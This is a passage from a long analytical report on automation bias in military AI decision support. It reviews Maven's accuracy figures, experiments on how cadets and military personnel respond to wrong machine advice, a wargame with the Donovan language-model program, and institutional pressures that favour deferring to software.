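Ohlund did not claim that the software could replace a staff. He told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. All three experiments found that software was much faster than people, but only DASH-3 found that it was clearly more accurate. According to the official accounts of the first two, its errors were on par with those of people.

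### How accurate is Maven?

Planning software can only be as good as the intelligence it uses. According to the best-known figures, which Military Times reported during the war with Iran, Maven correctly identifies objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

These numbers are older than the war. Military Times took them from a 2024 Bloomberg report, which it says published Pentagon data. The report is probably Manson's feature *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, which Pierson (2026) cites in her account of Maven in *Sensing the Threat*. Manson told Tech Policy Press, in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that she began writing about Maven in about 2023, when the Army's 18th Airborne Corps gave her an unclassified demonstration. The software behind the 60% figure was therefore probably in use in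 2023 or early 2024, at least a year before US forces used Maven against Iran.

A single accuracy figure can also describe very different systems. Suppose an area contains 100 launchers, and the software marks 50 vehicles, of which 40 are launchers. Its alerts are right 80% of the time, but it has found only 40% of the launchers. An officer deciding whether to strike a marked vehicle needs the first number, while one deciding whether a road is safe needs the second. Nobody can say how large Maven's disadvantage was without knowing which of these the 60% resembles and whether the human analysts had the same images and time.

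Maven's software had certainly been less reliable than people. When the project first sent it to Somalia, special operators found it useless and disconnected it. Even after it had begun to help them, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus. But he also describes a live raid in which it spotted a person hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Software may therefore catch some human mistakes even if it makes more mistakes overall.

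Newer claims are more favourable but come without numbers. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, took over Maven's image recognition in January 2023. Its undated web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists objectives with which Maven has already helped military commands. One is improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". It is unclear whether the models have reached that level or only moved towards it. Pierson, a former director of analysis at the agency, writes that analysts treat automation as merely advisory "even when models outperform human-only workflows", but she does not report by how much or on which tasks.

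Pierson explains why good performance on one task may not carry over to another. An analyst tracking an army's movements may only need to know that an object is a tank. An officer choosing targets may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90, two similar Russian designs, because the difference can have legal and military consequences. The software needs many carefully labelled images to learn such distinctions, and the labels go out of date as the enemy modifies its vehicles and finds new ways to hide them.

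The agency has begun to test its models formally. It has set evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them within Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Its staff may therefore know much more about the software's error rates than the public does. In March 2026, about a month into the war, Bateman and Manson (2026) were still asking in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* how well AI performs on the battlefield, and key details were "largely hidden".

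Conditions in Iran may have made the software more reliable there than it would be in Ukraine. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets on his front because both sides camouflage their equipment. He thinks it works better in a large offensive against targets in the open, and Military Times suggests that Iran's fixed bases may fit that description.

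The confidence level a program displays can be much higher than its accuracy. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. An officer who took that rating literally would have expected 10 mistakes in 100 labels and got about 75. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, blamed the training data. A program calculates its confidence from the examples it was trained on, so the rating can stay high when the real scene is unlike any of them.

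### When should a person overrule the machine?

Even a fallible machine may do better without a reviewer, because reviewers make mistakes too. Some arithmetic shows when this happens. Take a judgement with only two possible answers, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher. The machine is right with probability *m*. A reviewer checks each answer and overrules a share *c* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the right ones. Since there are only two possible answers, overruling a wrong one always gives the right one.

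A final answer can be correct in two ways. Either the machine was right and the reviewer left its answer alone, which has probability *m*(1 − *f*), or the machine was wrong and the reviewer caught it, which has probability (1 − *m*)*c*. The accuracy of the two together is therefore:

*m*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *m*)*c*

Suppose the reviewer catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrules 5% of correct answers, so that *c* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.05. A 40% catch rate is realistic for someone who relies heavily on a machine, since the students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight simulator rejected about 35% of the wrong instructions. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the accuracy of machine and reviewer together is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.895, slightly worse than the machine alone. The same reviewer raises the accuracy of a machine that is right 60% of the time to 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.73,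 a gain of 13 percentage points.

Review improves accuracy whenever the machine's accuracy, *m*, is less than *c*/(*c* + *f*), where *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and *f* is the share of its correct answers that he wrongly overrules. Here that threshold is about 0.89. Above it, the machine makes so few errors that the reviewer introduces more than he corrects. If a tool really were right 97% of the time on a judgement like this, a reviewer who catches 40% of its errors could overrule only about 1% of its correct answers without lowering accuracy.

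The result also depends on the reviewer's own ability. Suppose he would be right 84% of the time if he judged every vehicle himself. If he instead reviews the weaker machine's labels in the way described, his accuracy falls to 73%. Maven's reported figures of 60% and 84% would produce this result if they applied to yes-or-no judgements, which they may not.

An average over all conditions can hide these differences. Take again the software that is right 95% of the time over desert and 60% over towns, and suppose that 80% of its labels come from the desert. The same reviewer now has three possible policies:

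| Policy | Accuracy in desert | Accuracy in towns | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 95.0% | 60.0% | 88.0% |
| Review every label | 92.3% | 73.0% | 88.4% |
| Review town labels only | 95.0% | 73.0% | 90.6% |

A headquarters that looked only at the overall figures for the first two policies would conclude that review is hardly worthwhile. If it measured desert and town separately, it would keep its reviewer on the towns, where he does the most good and where mistakes are most likely to kill civilians.

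The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a commander should not. In the example with 90% accuracy, review removes four errors from every 100 labels and adds 4.5. If the four would have led to strikes on farm lorries, and the added errors let launchers escape for the moment, the commander may well accept the small loss of accuracy. The values of *c* and *f* will also change with workload, since a reviewer with 14 seconds per target will catch fewer errors than one with an hour.

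Deferring to a machine is therefore reasonable when tests have shown that it is reliable on the same task, in similar terrain and weather, and against an enemy who hides in similar ways. The tests also have to cover the version in use, which is difficult for a system whose language model changed in 2026. Neither the 97% from Las Vegas nor the 60% from Bloomberg meets that standard for a headquarters at war, so an officer cannot use the first to justify deferring to the software or the second to justify ignoring it.

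## Do military people over-trust machines when tested?

Few researchers have tested how soldiers respond to wrong advice from a machine, and those who have did not find soldiers unusually trusting. West Point cadets followed an algorithm's wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of about the same age who did the same task. Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from software than when it came from human officers. The clearest signs of over-trust come from a survey experiment whose participants mostly had no relevant expertise and from one team in an Army wargame.

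### What would show that armed forces are more prone

A good test would give soldiers and comparable civilians the same task, with advice that is sometimes wrong and evidence that would let them notice the errors. Some participants would get the advice from a machine and others from a person. Without the civilians, a finding that 30% of officers followed a wrong label from a targeting program couldn't show that armed forces are especially prone to automation bias, because 30% of civilians might do the same. Without the human advice, it couldn't show that the officers defer to machines in particular, because they might follow a wrong label from a human analyst just as often.

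For the result to apply to a headquarters, the soldiers should also be staff officers who work with the software long enough to get used to it. No published study appears to meet all these conditions. The West Point study comes closest, because it has the civilian comparison and the human adviser, but its participants were students who spent about 12 minutes on the survey.

### The aircraft task

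The West Point researchers reused a task from an earlier survey of civilians, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which covered 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and used the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly.

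In each round, participants first gave their own answer. In control rounds, that answer was final. In the other rounds, they received advice from a "team member", which the survey described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Some read that this adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", and others that its testing and training were still going on. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

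Horowitz and Kahn asked participants each question twice and counted any changed answer as a switch. This avoids mistaking people who already agreed with the algorithm for people it persuaded, which can happen when researchers compare only final answers.

The researchers expected the switching rate to rise and then fall as people knew more about AI. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overrate their understanding of it. They measured each person's background in AI by combining a short quiz, exposure to the subject in the news and elsewhere, and experience with programming and AI tools. After advice from an algorithm, people with the least background switched their answers 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most.

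Horowitz and Kahn interpret this curve as algorithm aversion at the bottom, automation bias in the middle and a better balance at the top. But the switching rate can't support those labels by itself, because it combines changes from wrong to right with changes from right to wrong. Someone who switches 25% of the time may be making better use of good advice than someone who switches 16% of the time. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an algorithm that has passed extensive tests.

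Another result better supports the top of the curve. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of AI-prompted switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% for those with the least background in AI to nearly 70% for those with the most. However, few participants were near the top. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on a background scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 got both quiz questions right. The 16% is therefore a statistical model's estimate for people the survey hardly reached.

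Members of the public switched more often for a human analyst than for an algorithm when the adviser had completed its testing, but more often for the algorithm when the adviser was still in training. They may have assumed that a half-trained program, unlike a half-trained person, is still fairly competent.

### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

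| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice in which a right answer became wrong | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, after statistical adjustment | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice in which a wrong answer became right (estimate) | about 5% | about 6% |

The second and third rows describe the same errors. The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The 18.2% and 8.3% cover only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, and are adjusted for differences in practice score, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. The 95% confidence intervals, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets, do not overlap.

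The estimates in the last row come from Kahn and colleagues' figures for what they call algorithm aversion. They report that participants failed to follow correct advice in 45.1% of the public's rounds and 44.4% of the cadets', and conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But these figures seem to include people who were right from the start and had nothing to change. Each of the 702 participants had five easier rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice, so there should be about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis contains 1,592 rounds, so it must include nearly all of them, not just those in which the algorithm disagreed with the participant.

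If the advice was right in half of these rounds, it led the public to switch from a wrong answer to the right one in about 50% − 45.1% = 4.9% of rounds, and the cadets in about 5.6%. A slightly uneven split would move these estimates by a few percentage points. The two groups probably gained about equally from good advice, while the cadets lost less from bad advice. The figures do not show that either group was averse to algorithms.

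### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education explains the gap between them and the public, though they say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches every cadet the basics of AI, and the cadets scored 0.41 on the AI background scale, against 0.25 for the public. But the adjusted analysis does not support this explanation, because AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice and the gap remained after adjustment for it. The analysis looked only for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the 2023 survey.

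Attention may be a better explanation. The civilians scored 52% in practice rounds that had two possible answers, a clear picture and no time limit. That is about what guessing would produce, which suggests that many of them were clicking through the survey. The cadets had volunteered after an email from their course director, and most of them had evidently learned the task. Adjusting for practice scores should remove part of this difference, but five rounds are a crude measure of effort.

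The two groups differed in other ways too. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, while the cadets were at an American academy and answered in 2025, when chatbots were much more familiar. The cadets' result is based on just 20 wrong switches in 516 rounds. One of the three researchers works at West Point, and the result reflects well on its training.

The cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it had completed its testing and in 4.6% when it had not. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made no significant difference to them, and neither factor significantly affected the public's decisions. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. But the researchers had made the "tested" adviser wrong just as often as the untested one, so the information about testing was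 worthless. An officer who believes what he reads about a program's testing has calibrated trust only if the description is accurate, and it may come from the company selling the program.

The cadets' opinions go against the idea that military people see machines as less fallible than humans. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than people, by a margin of 6.9 percentage points, while among the public those who agreed led by 26.6 points. Yet cadets were more likely than the public to agree that AI is exciting and has many beneficial uses. An officer's eagerness to adopt AI tools is therefore a poor guide to whether he thinks they hardly ever make mistakes.

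Serving officers might not do as well. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, says in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The task was also hypothetical, with no combat stress or lives at stake. It tested only commission errors, because participants had no second chance to answer in the rounds without advice.

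The design of the task probably reduced reliance on the machine in both groups. Participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven often sees the software's label first. They also had only ten rounds to get used to the adviser. According to Lyell and Coiera's review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen good results from a program for six months may therefore be easier to mislead than a cadet who has just started using it.

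### Israeli personnel and strike decisions

In the largest test of military people, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a decision-support system used in real targeting. According to the abstract, which Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", particularly when a strike threatened extensive harm to civilians and their property.

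*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap disappeared when participants had more detailed information about the target. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, but he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

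The result is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's, but weaker evidence that they would catch a machine's mistakes. Suppose 70% of them would approve a mistaken strike if a human officer recommended it, and 60% would if software did. An experimenter would correctly report that they trusted the software less, but 60% would still have approved killing the wrong person. To measure over-trust, researchers need to know how often people approve strikes that they should have refused on the available evidence.

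For the same reason, closing the gap is not necessarily an improvement. According to the abstract, the explanatory features reduced aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations. The explanations have helped if soldiers approve more of the software's strikes because they can now see good evidence for them, but have made automation bias more likely if a few plausible details merely make soldiers more comfortable with whatever the software proposes.

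### Australian cadets behind a remote gun

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested soldiers' reactions to wrong labels in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield*. In 2024 they asked 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to imagine operating a remote gun to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached carrying either a weapon or something harmless, such as a phone or camera. Their orders allowed them to fire, by clicking the mouse, only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

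The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees chose correctly. In one series of clips, at the higher resolution, the estimated effect of correct labels was 0.00 on the statistical model's scale, with a margin of error of about ±0.4, compared with 1.72 for what the stranger was carrying. The experiment therefore can't rule out a modest influence from the labels, but the trainees relied much more on what they believed they saw.

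The trainees were not very reliable at judging threats by eye. If the model is a standard logit, its estimates imply that they chose correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger in those clips carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when he carried a camera. In the other 71% or so of camera cases, they shot someone who posed no threat. Correct labels could have warned them but did not measurably help. The trainees avoided automation bias, but they also ignored a machine that might have prevented some of these shootings.

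Dobos and colleagues told the trainees that the labels might be wrong, so the trainees may have disregarded them altogether. The trainees could also watch the stranger directly. A staff officer often has only a label, a map and a summary, so he has less reason to think he can judge for himself.

### Professionals who discount advice

National security professionals have also lost accuracy by discounting a machine's advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that lay people generally gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate. NSI's *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* (2019), a summary of a talk by Jennifer Logg, identifies these forecasters as national security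 professionals.

This makes forecasts less accurate. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a border clash at 20%, and an algorithm with a better record puts it at 60%. If he moves only to 30%, he has gone a quarter of the way towards the better forecast and kept most of his error, though he may feel that he has taken the advice into account.

This is another comparison in which professionals deferred less than the public. However, not all national security professionals are soldiers, and forecasting gives people plenty of time to form their own opinions. The professionals may also have been reluctant to take advice from anyone, which would be overconfidence rather than distrust of machines.

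### What US officers say about trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic decisions (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). These officers are much closer than cadets to the people who run a headquarters. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent reads descriptions of systems whose features vary at random. Comparing the answers shows which features raise or lower trust.

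In the Brookings Institution version of *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reports that service members generally questioned the merits of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal opponent. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and the regulation of its use. People who trusted machines simply for being machines would have cared less about these conditions. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* describes his related work on AI-enhanced weapons, in which he varied nine attributes covering how forces used the technology, what it achieved and who oversaw it.

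But distrust does not always stop people from using a machine. Lushenko's *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023) concerns officers who support such technologies without trusting them, which he calls a serious problem. The students in Skitka's flight simulator underrated their automated aid but still followed most of its wrong instructions. An officer's sceptical answer on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that they will check a machine's target list on duty.

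### A false nuclear warning

The most alarming result comes from Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*. Tao gave 113 people five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack, and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data. After each of the first four crises, all participants learned whether North Korea had launched.

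In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the supposed AI put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among people whose AI had been reliable in the first four crises, 31.4% launched the strike, compared with 8.8% of those without an AI and 9.1% of those whose AI had earlier made an obviously unreasonable assessment.

The AI's assessment came entirely from the 25 indicators that participants could read for themselves, so they had no reason to think it had information about a secret troop movement. Still, four good predictions are some evidence that an adviser reads indicators well, and a person with less than two minutes to decide might reasonably give its assessment some weight. The result is worrying because so many people let that assessment outweigh their own reading when deciding whether to start a nuclear war.

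The numbers are small. The percentages are consistent with 11 launches among 35 people with the reliable AI, three among 34 with no AI and four among 44 with the AI that had failed. Tao also points out that no group received the same assessment from a human expert, so participants might have followed any confident adviser. Of the participants, 68% reported no significant relevant expertise. The experiment shows that a brief run of good advice can make some people follow a dangerous recommendation, but not whether officers are more or less likely than others to do so.

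### Staff officers in a wargame

Only the Army War College's wargames show staff officers working as a team with a language model. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game held in July 2025 during a course for officers on the staffs of theatre armies, the Army headquarters responsible for whole regions. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it, but the officers turned to it as soon as the rules allowed.

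Donovan produced a plan that looked sound but ignored resource limits. About thirty minutes into play, the officers realised that it would not work, but one of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say that the plan had anchored the team, meaning that the officers kept thinking in terms of the first proposal after they had reason to abandon it, and that the delay nearly made them lose the game.

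The officer's remark is a clear case of automation bias, because he deferred to the machine after the team had found evidence against it. But it was a single remark, and his team did notice the flaw and eventually changed course. Teams also become attached to bad plans written by a colleague, and the article does not compare this team with one that started from a human plan. Wilcox and Metcalf, who argue against handing staff work to AI, call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential".

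Another exercise that month went differently. Army strategists on a basic course had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. They evidently did not feel bound by Donovan's first recommendation, because their final proposal was far less aggressive. However, they failed to consider Taiwan, and Donovan did not prompt them to. This resembles an omission error, but they might well have overlooked Taiwan without a machine. The exercise materials did not mention it, and the facilitator had noticed students leaving it out ever since it became less prominent in the news.

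Unlike experiments on individuals, the wargame also shows that an officer who tells his colleagues the machine approved a plan may trust the machine, or may only be giving a reason he expects them to accept. Kahn and colleagues point out that a force could use its standard procedures to direct its people to trust algorithms more than their accuracy warrants, and that the resulting mistakes would come from the organisation's decisions, not an individual's bias. They suggest testing this on teams in a laboratory.

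## What in the way armed forces are organised favours the machine's answer?

A headquarters can act on a machine's wrong answer even if none of its officers thinks highly of machines. They may have more to read than they can manage, or more to lose by objecting than by agreeing. These pressures come from how a force divides its work, judges its people and buys its equipment. Researchers have hardly measured how much each pressure adds to automation bias, so the case for most of them rests on reasoning and a few examples.

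### More work than a staff can check

Maven processes 6 million pages in a day. At two minutes a page, reading them all would take 20,000 people working ten hours each. No army will pay for that, so software has to choose what people see, and nobody can check everything it leaves out.

Armed forces add to their analysts' workload when they buy weapons and sensors. Guided weapons and drones require whole organisational structures devoted to finding targets (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A guided bomb needs an exact location, and every drone sends back more video to search. If a force buys drones faster than it trains analysts, it can't refuse the software without leaving most of the video unwatched.

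Commanders also want large numbers of targets. US forces struck an average of about 340 a day in Iran. In Israel, a system called Gospel recommended 200 infrastructure targets in under two weeks, whereas human officers might have produced 50 in a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At roughly a hundred times the old rate, a staff of the same size working the same hours could give each target about 1% of the attention it used to get. The actual drop in attention was probably smaller, since Israel may have added reviewers and the older rate may reflect lower demand.

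Quantity is easier to measure than success. Jon Lindsay, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, observes that goals in war are ambiguous and keep changing, so military organisations tend to measure their own performance instead. A targeting section can count its approved targets at the end of the day, but it may not learn for months whether the strikes weakened the enemy. An officer who rejects ten doubtful targets lowers the number his superiors see, and that number does not reflect any civilians he has spared.

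### Objecting and taking the blame

Suppose a general wants 50 targets by evening and a captain doubts one of them. To object, the captain must interrupt a colonel, delay the list and defend a suspicion against the software's confidence level, but he has nothing to explain if he agrees. Objecting is harder still when a superior insists that staff run their work through AI, because criticism of the software may then sound like criticism of the superior.

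Rank and consensus discouraged people from voicing doubts long before AI. After an official inquiry criticised flawed intelligence and groupthink in Britain's decision to invade Iraq, the Ministry of Defence issued a handbook in 2018 that told staff everyone could challenge a decision. But the Iraq case can't show that rank makes people defer to machines in particular. A lieutenant might even find it easier to contradict a colonel if the software's output supports the lieutenant's view. To separate deference to rank from deference to software, researchers would have to give several staffs the same flawed plan, attribute it to software for some and to a senior officer for others, and count the objections.

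Designers can also make it easier or harder to disagree with the machine. Schwarz's *Silicon Valley Goes to War* describes the "ethical governor", a program proposed by the roboticist Ron Arkin and his co-author Patrick Ulam to check whether an armed robot may lawfully fire. If the program blocks an attack, the operator can override it only with a second operator's agreement and a validation key. This extra work discourages attacks. A headquarters that required a written justification for rejecting a target, but only a click for accepting one, would encourage them.

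Blame can have the same effect. Suppose an officer expects two units of blame if he follows the software and it is wrong, because he can say he followed procedure, and ten units if he overrules it and it was right. If *p* is the probability that the software is wrong, his expected blame is 2*p* for following it and 10(1 − *p*) for overruling it. Overruling brings less expected blame only when *p* is above 10/12, or about 83%. An officer who is 75% sure that the "launcher" is a grain lorry would therefore still pass it on. This is a commission error, even though he does not overestimate the software and has weighed the evidence correctly.

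If his superiors reversed the penalties, with ten units for passing on a lorry and two for letting a launcher go, he would reject any target he thought more than 17% likely to be a lorry. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a force can produce or prevent deference through what it punishes, without changing what anyone believes about machines.

It is unclear whether the penalties officers actually face encourage them to follow the software or to check it. Schwarz argues that people use machines to shift responsibility away from themselves, but she also borrows Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system he barely controls. An officer who expects to take the blame gets no protection from following the software and has good reason to check it. Lindsay notes that armed forces hold commanders and soldiers accountable and sometimes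 investigate their decisions in courts martial. Küsters and Conradie (2026) are more pessimistic in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, arguing that forces formally keep a human in the loop while incentives, automation bias and political resistance to accountability undermine his oversight.

In her part of *Myth, Power, and Agency* (2025), by Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, Ingvild Bode says that anyone accountable for a decision needs authority, information, time and the capacity to deliberate. Punishing an officer who had none of these would not have helped him catch an error.

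### What standard formats leave out

Staffs use standard forms so that they can combine reports from different sources, such as a corporal and a satellite analyst. A form might record "launcher, 87%, 14:20" but have no box for an informant's report that the vehicle was a grain lorry. Officers who receive the entry see the finding but not the disagreement, and may assume that someone resolved any doubt when nobody had anywhere to record it.

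The same standardisation helps the software work. Lindsay argues that automation succeeds where an organisation has already broken a task into stable steps, with shared procedures and plenty of consistent data. A headquarters that lets analysts report in their own words preserves more of their doubts but gives the software less consistent data. A standard form with the original sources and any dissent attached may preserve those doubts and keep the data consistent, but staff would still have to read the attachments.

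Formats can affect moral questions as well as factual ones. In *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz (2025) objects that forces turn the question of how much civilian harm is permissible into a calculation of "collateral damage". Suppose an officer may approve any strike estimated to kill five civilians or fewer, and the software estimates four. The strike is within his authority, and a busy staff may stop there without asking whether this target is worth four lives. Staffs estimated civilian harm before they had AI, so Schwarz's objection is partly to military bureaucracy. Software makes the problem worse by producing the number faster and in a form that looks finished.

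Screens may also push people towards action. Schwarz compares the effect to the red symbol on a phone's messaging app, which users learn to expect and respond to. She draws on research into commercial interfaces and acknowledges that too little work has been done on military ones. Her argument is a reason to study how officers respond to a list of flashing targets, but it doesn't establish that they respond as phone users do.

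### Procurement that rewards adoption

The people who buy and sell military software gain when others use it. Lindsay argues that the services and their contractors have political and economic incentives to oversell AI and to undervalue the human work behind it. A few organisations receive the benefits of a contract, while the risks are spread across many people who have less reason to lobby against it.

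His historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's project to shoot down ballistic missiles with the help of automated systems. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its panel on battle-management computing because he thought nobody could make the software reliable without testing it in a real war. Parnas wrote that colleagues had told him they knew the system couldn't be built, but wanted the project to continue because it might fund good research. This is one critic's account of a system that remained a research project, but it shows how an institution can promote a machine that some of the people involved don't trust.

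Marijn Hoijtink, another contributor to *Myth, Power, and Agency*, describes a newer habit that armed forces share with Silicon Valley of treating failure as a necessary step towards progress. A failed trial then becomes a reason for another. Early tests such as the DASH experiments can reveal faults while they are easy to fix. Experimenting in an actual war is more dangerous, because officers must rely on software before anyone knows its error rate.

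Suppliers may also present human discussion as a weakness. Scale, whose Donovan program misled a team in the Army War College's wargame, tells potential customers that NATO is slowest in its "staff-heavy, consensus-bound decision-making". Consensus among 32 governments is certainly slow, but the wargame team discovered through staff discussion that Donovan's plan would not work. Scale's sales argument shows what the company expects to appeal to NATO officers, but it is not evidence of what they believe.

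Procurement better explains why software is on so many desks than why people believe it. The best-known figures for Maven's accuracy are much older than those for its number of users. An office that reports users but not errors can easily show success, and its staff will have little information for judging when to trust the software.

### Schwarz and Promethean shame

Schwarz's explanation starts with an idea from Günther Anders, a German-born philosopher who wrote about automation and nuclear weapons after the Second World War. Anders used the term "Promethean shame" for the inferiority people feel when faced with the perfection of what they have made. The name refers to Prometheus, who in Greek myth formed humans from clay and stole fire for them. Engineers can keep repairing and improving machines, but people have much the same abilities as their ancestors. People who judge themselves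 by a machine's strengths, such as speed and consistency, will always fall short.

In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, Schwarz argues that people who feel this way are more likely to seek "authority and absolution" in machines when they face a hard decision. The machine's answer has authority because it seems better than their own, and offers absolution because it relieves them of guilt. Each time they hand over a decision, they get less practice at making them. Schwarz calls the result moral de-skilling, and it makes it harder for them to keep the next decision for themselves. Anders feared the same thing in 1956, when he described computers as "electronic conscience automatons" that take responsibility while the human stands aside.

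Headquarters staff could lose the habit of arguing over targets. An intelligence officer and a lawyer might once have spent half an hour discussing whether a farmhouse was worth attacking. If software now ranks the target and estimates civilian harm, they may approve the strike in a minute, and after a year neither may be much good at the longer discussion. The description of Schwarz's episode of Command and Control warns of a lack of "friction, debate, argument, dissension" and complains that armed forces have ignored the lessons of Lavender, an Israeli program that scored people as possible targets.

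Schwarz goes further in her 2025 essay and calls AI's emphasis on speed "utterly incompatible" with ethical deliberation. This is too strong, because software that saves a staff three hours of sorting reports could give it three more hours to discuss the targets. Whether the staff gets those hours depends on its commander, who may ask for more targets instead.

Schwarz's theory overlaps with ordinary automation bias, and she cites the engineer Missy Cummings's research on the bias to support it. But automation bias does harm only when the machine is wrong. Schwarz would object even to a machine that never misidentified a vehicle, because she thinks that people who decide to kill must feel responsible for the decision. An experiment could not settle that moral claim, though it could test her causal claim that a sense of inferiority makes people defer.

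If she is right, then among officers with the same workload and the same estimate of the software's accuracy, those who feel most inferior to it should follow its wrong answers most often. Headquarters that have used targeting software for a year should also debate each target less than they did before, and do it less well when the software fails. Researchers could check this with recordings of targeting meetings. The theory would be in doubt if deference depended only on time pressure and the software's record, or if staff resumed debating as soon as they had an extra hour.

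The experiments so far do not support the idea that people defer to machines for absolution. Israeli personnel were especially averse to the software's recommendations when many civilians might die, which is when a person seeking absolution should want them most. People can also defer to a machine they underrate, as the students in Skitka's flight simulator did. But these experiments were short, and the change Schwarz describes could take years of daily use.

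It is also hard to tell shame at being inferior to machines from a practical judgement about human weakness. *Technological Totalitarianism*, an essay on Anders published by the Political Theology Network, presents the human as the "weakest link" in a world of machines. The Atlantic Council similarly calls humans the most vulnerable element of military AI, but partly because phishing attacks can trick users into giving away access, which a security officer can worry about without feeling any such shame.

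*Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* notes that Anders used exaggeration as a philosophical method and said that his writings did not form a system, so his claims are not scientific hypotheses. His military example is doubtful. As the Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* retells it, General Douglas MacArthur lost the power to make strategic decisions in the Korean War to an "electronic brain". But President Truman dismissed MacArthur in 1951 after a public dispute over how far to widen the war, which is enough to explain his loss of authority. Anders is more useful as a warning about what officers could become. He did not think this was inevitable, since he held people responsible for going along with their machines.

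### Lindsay's case for institutions

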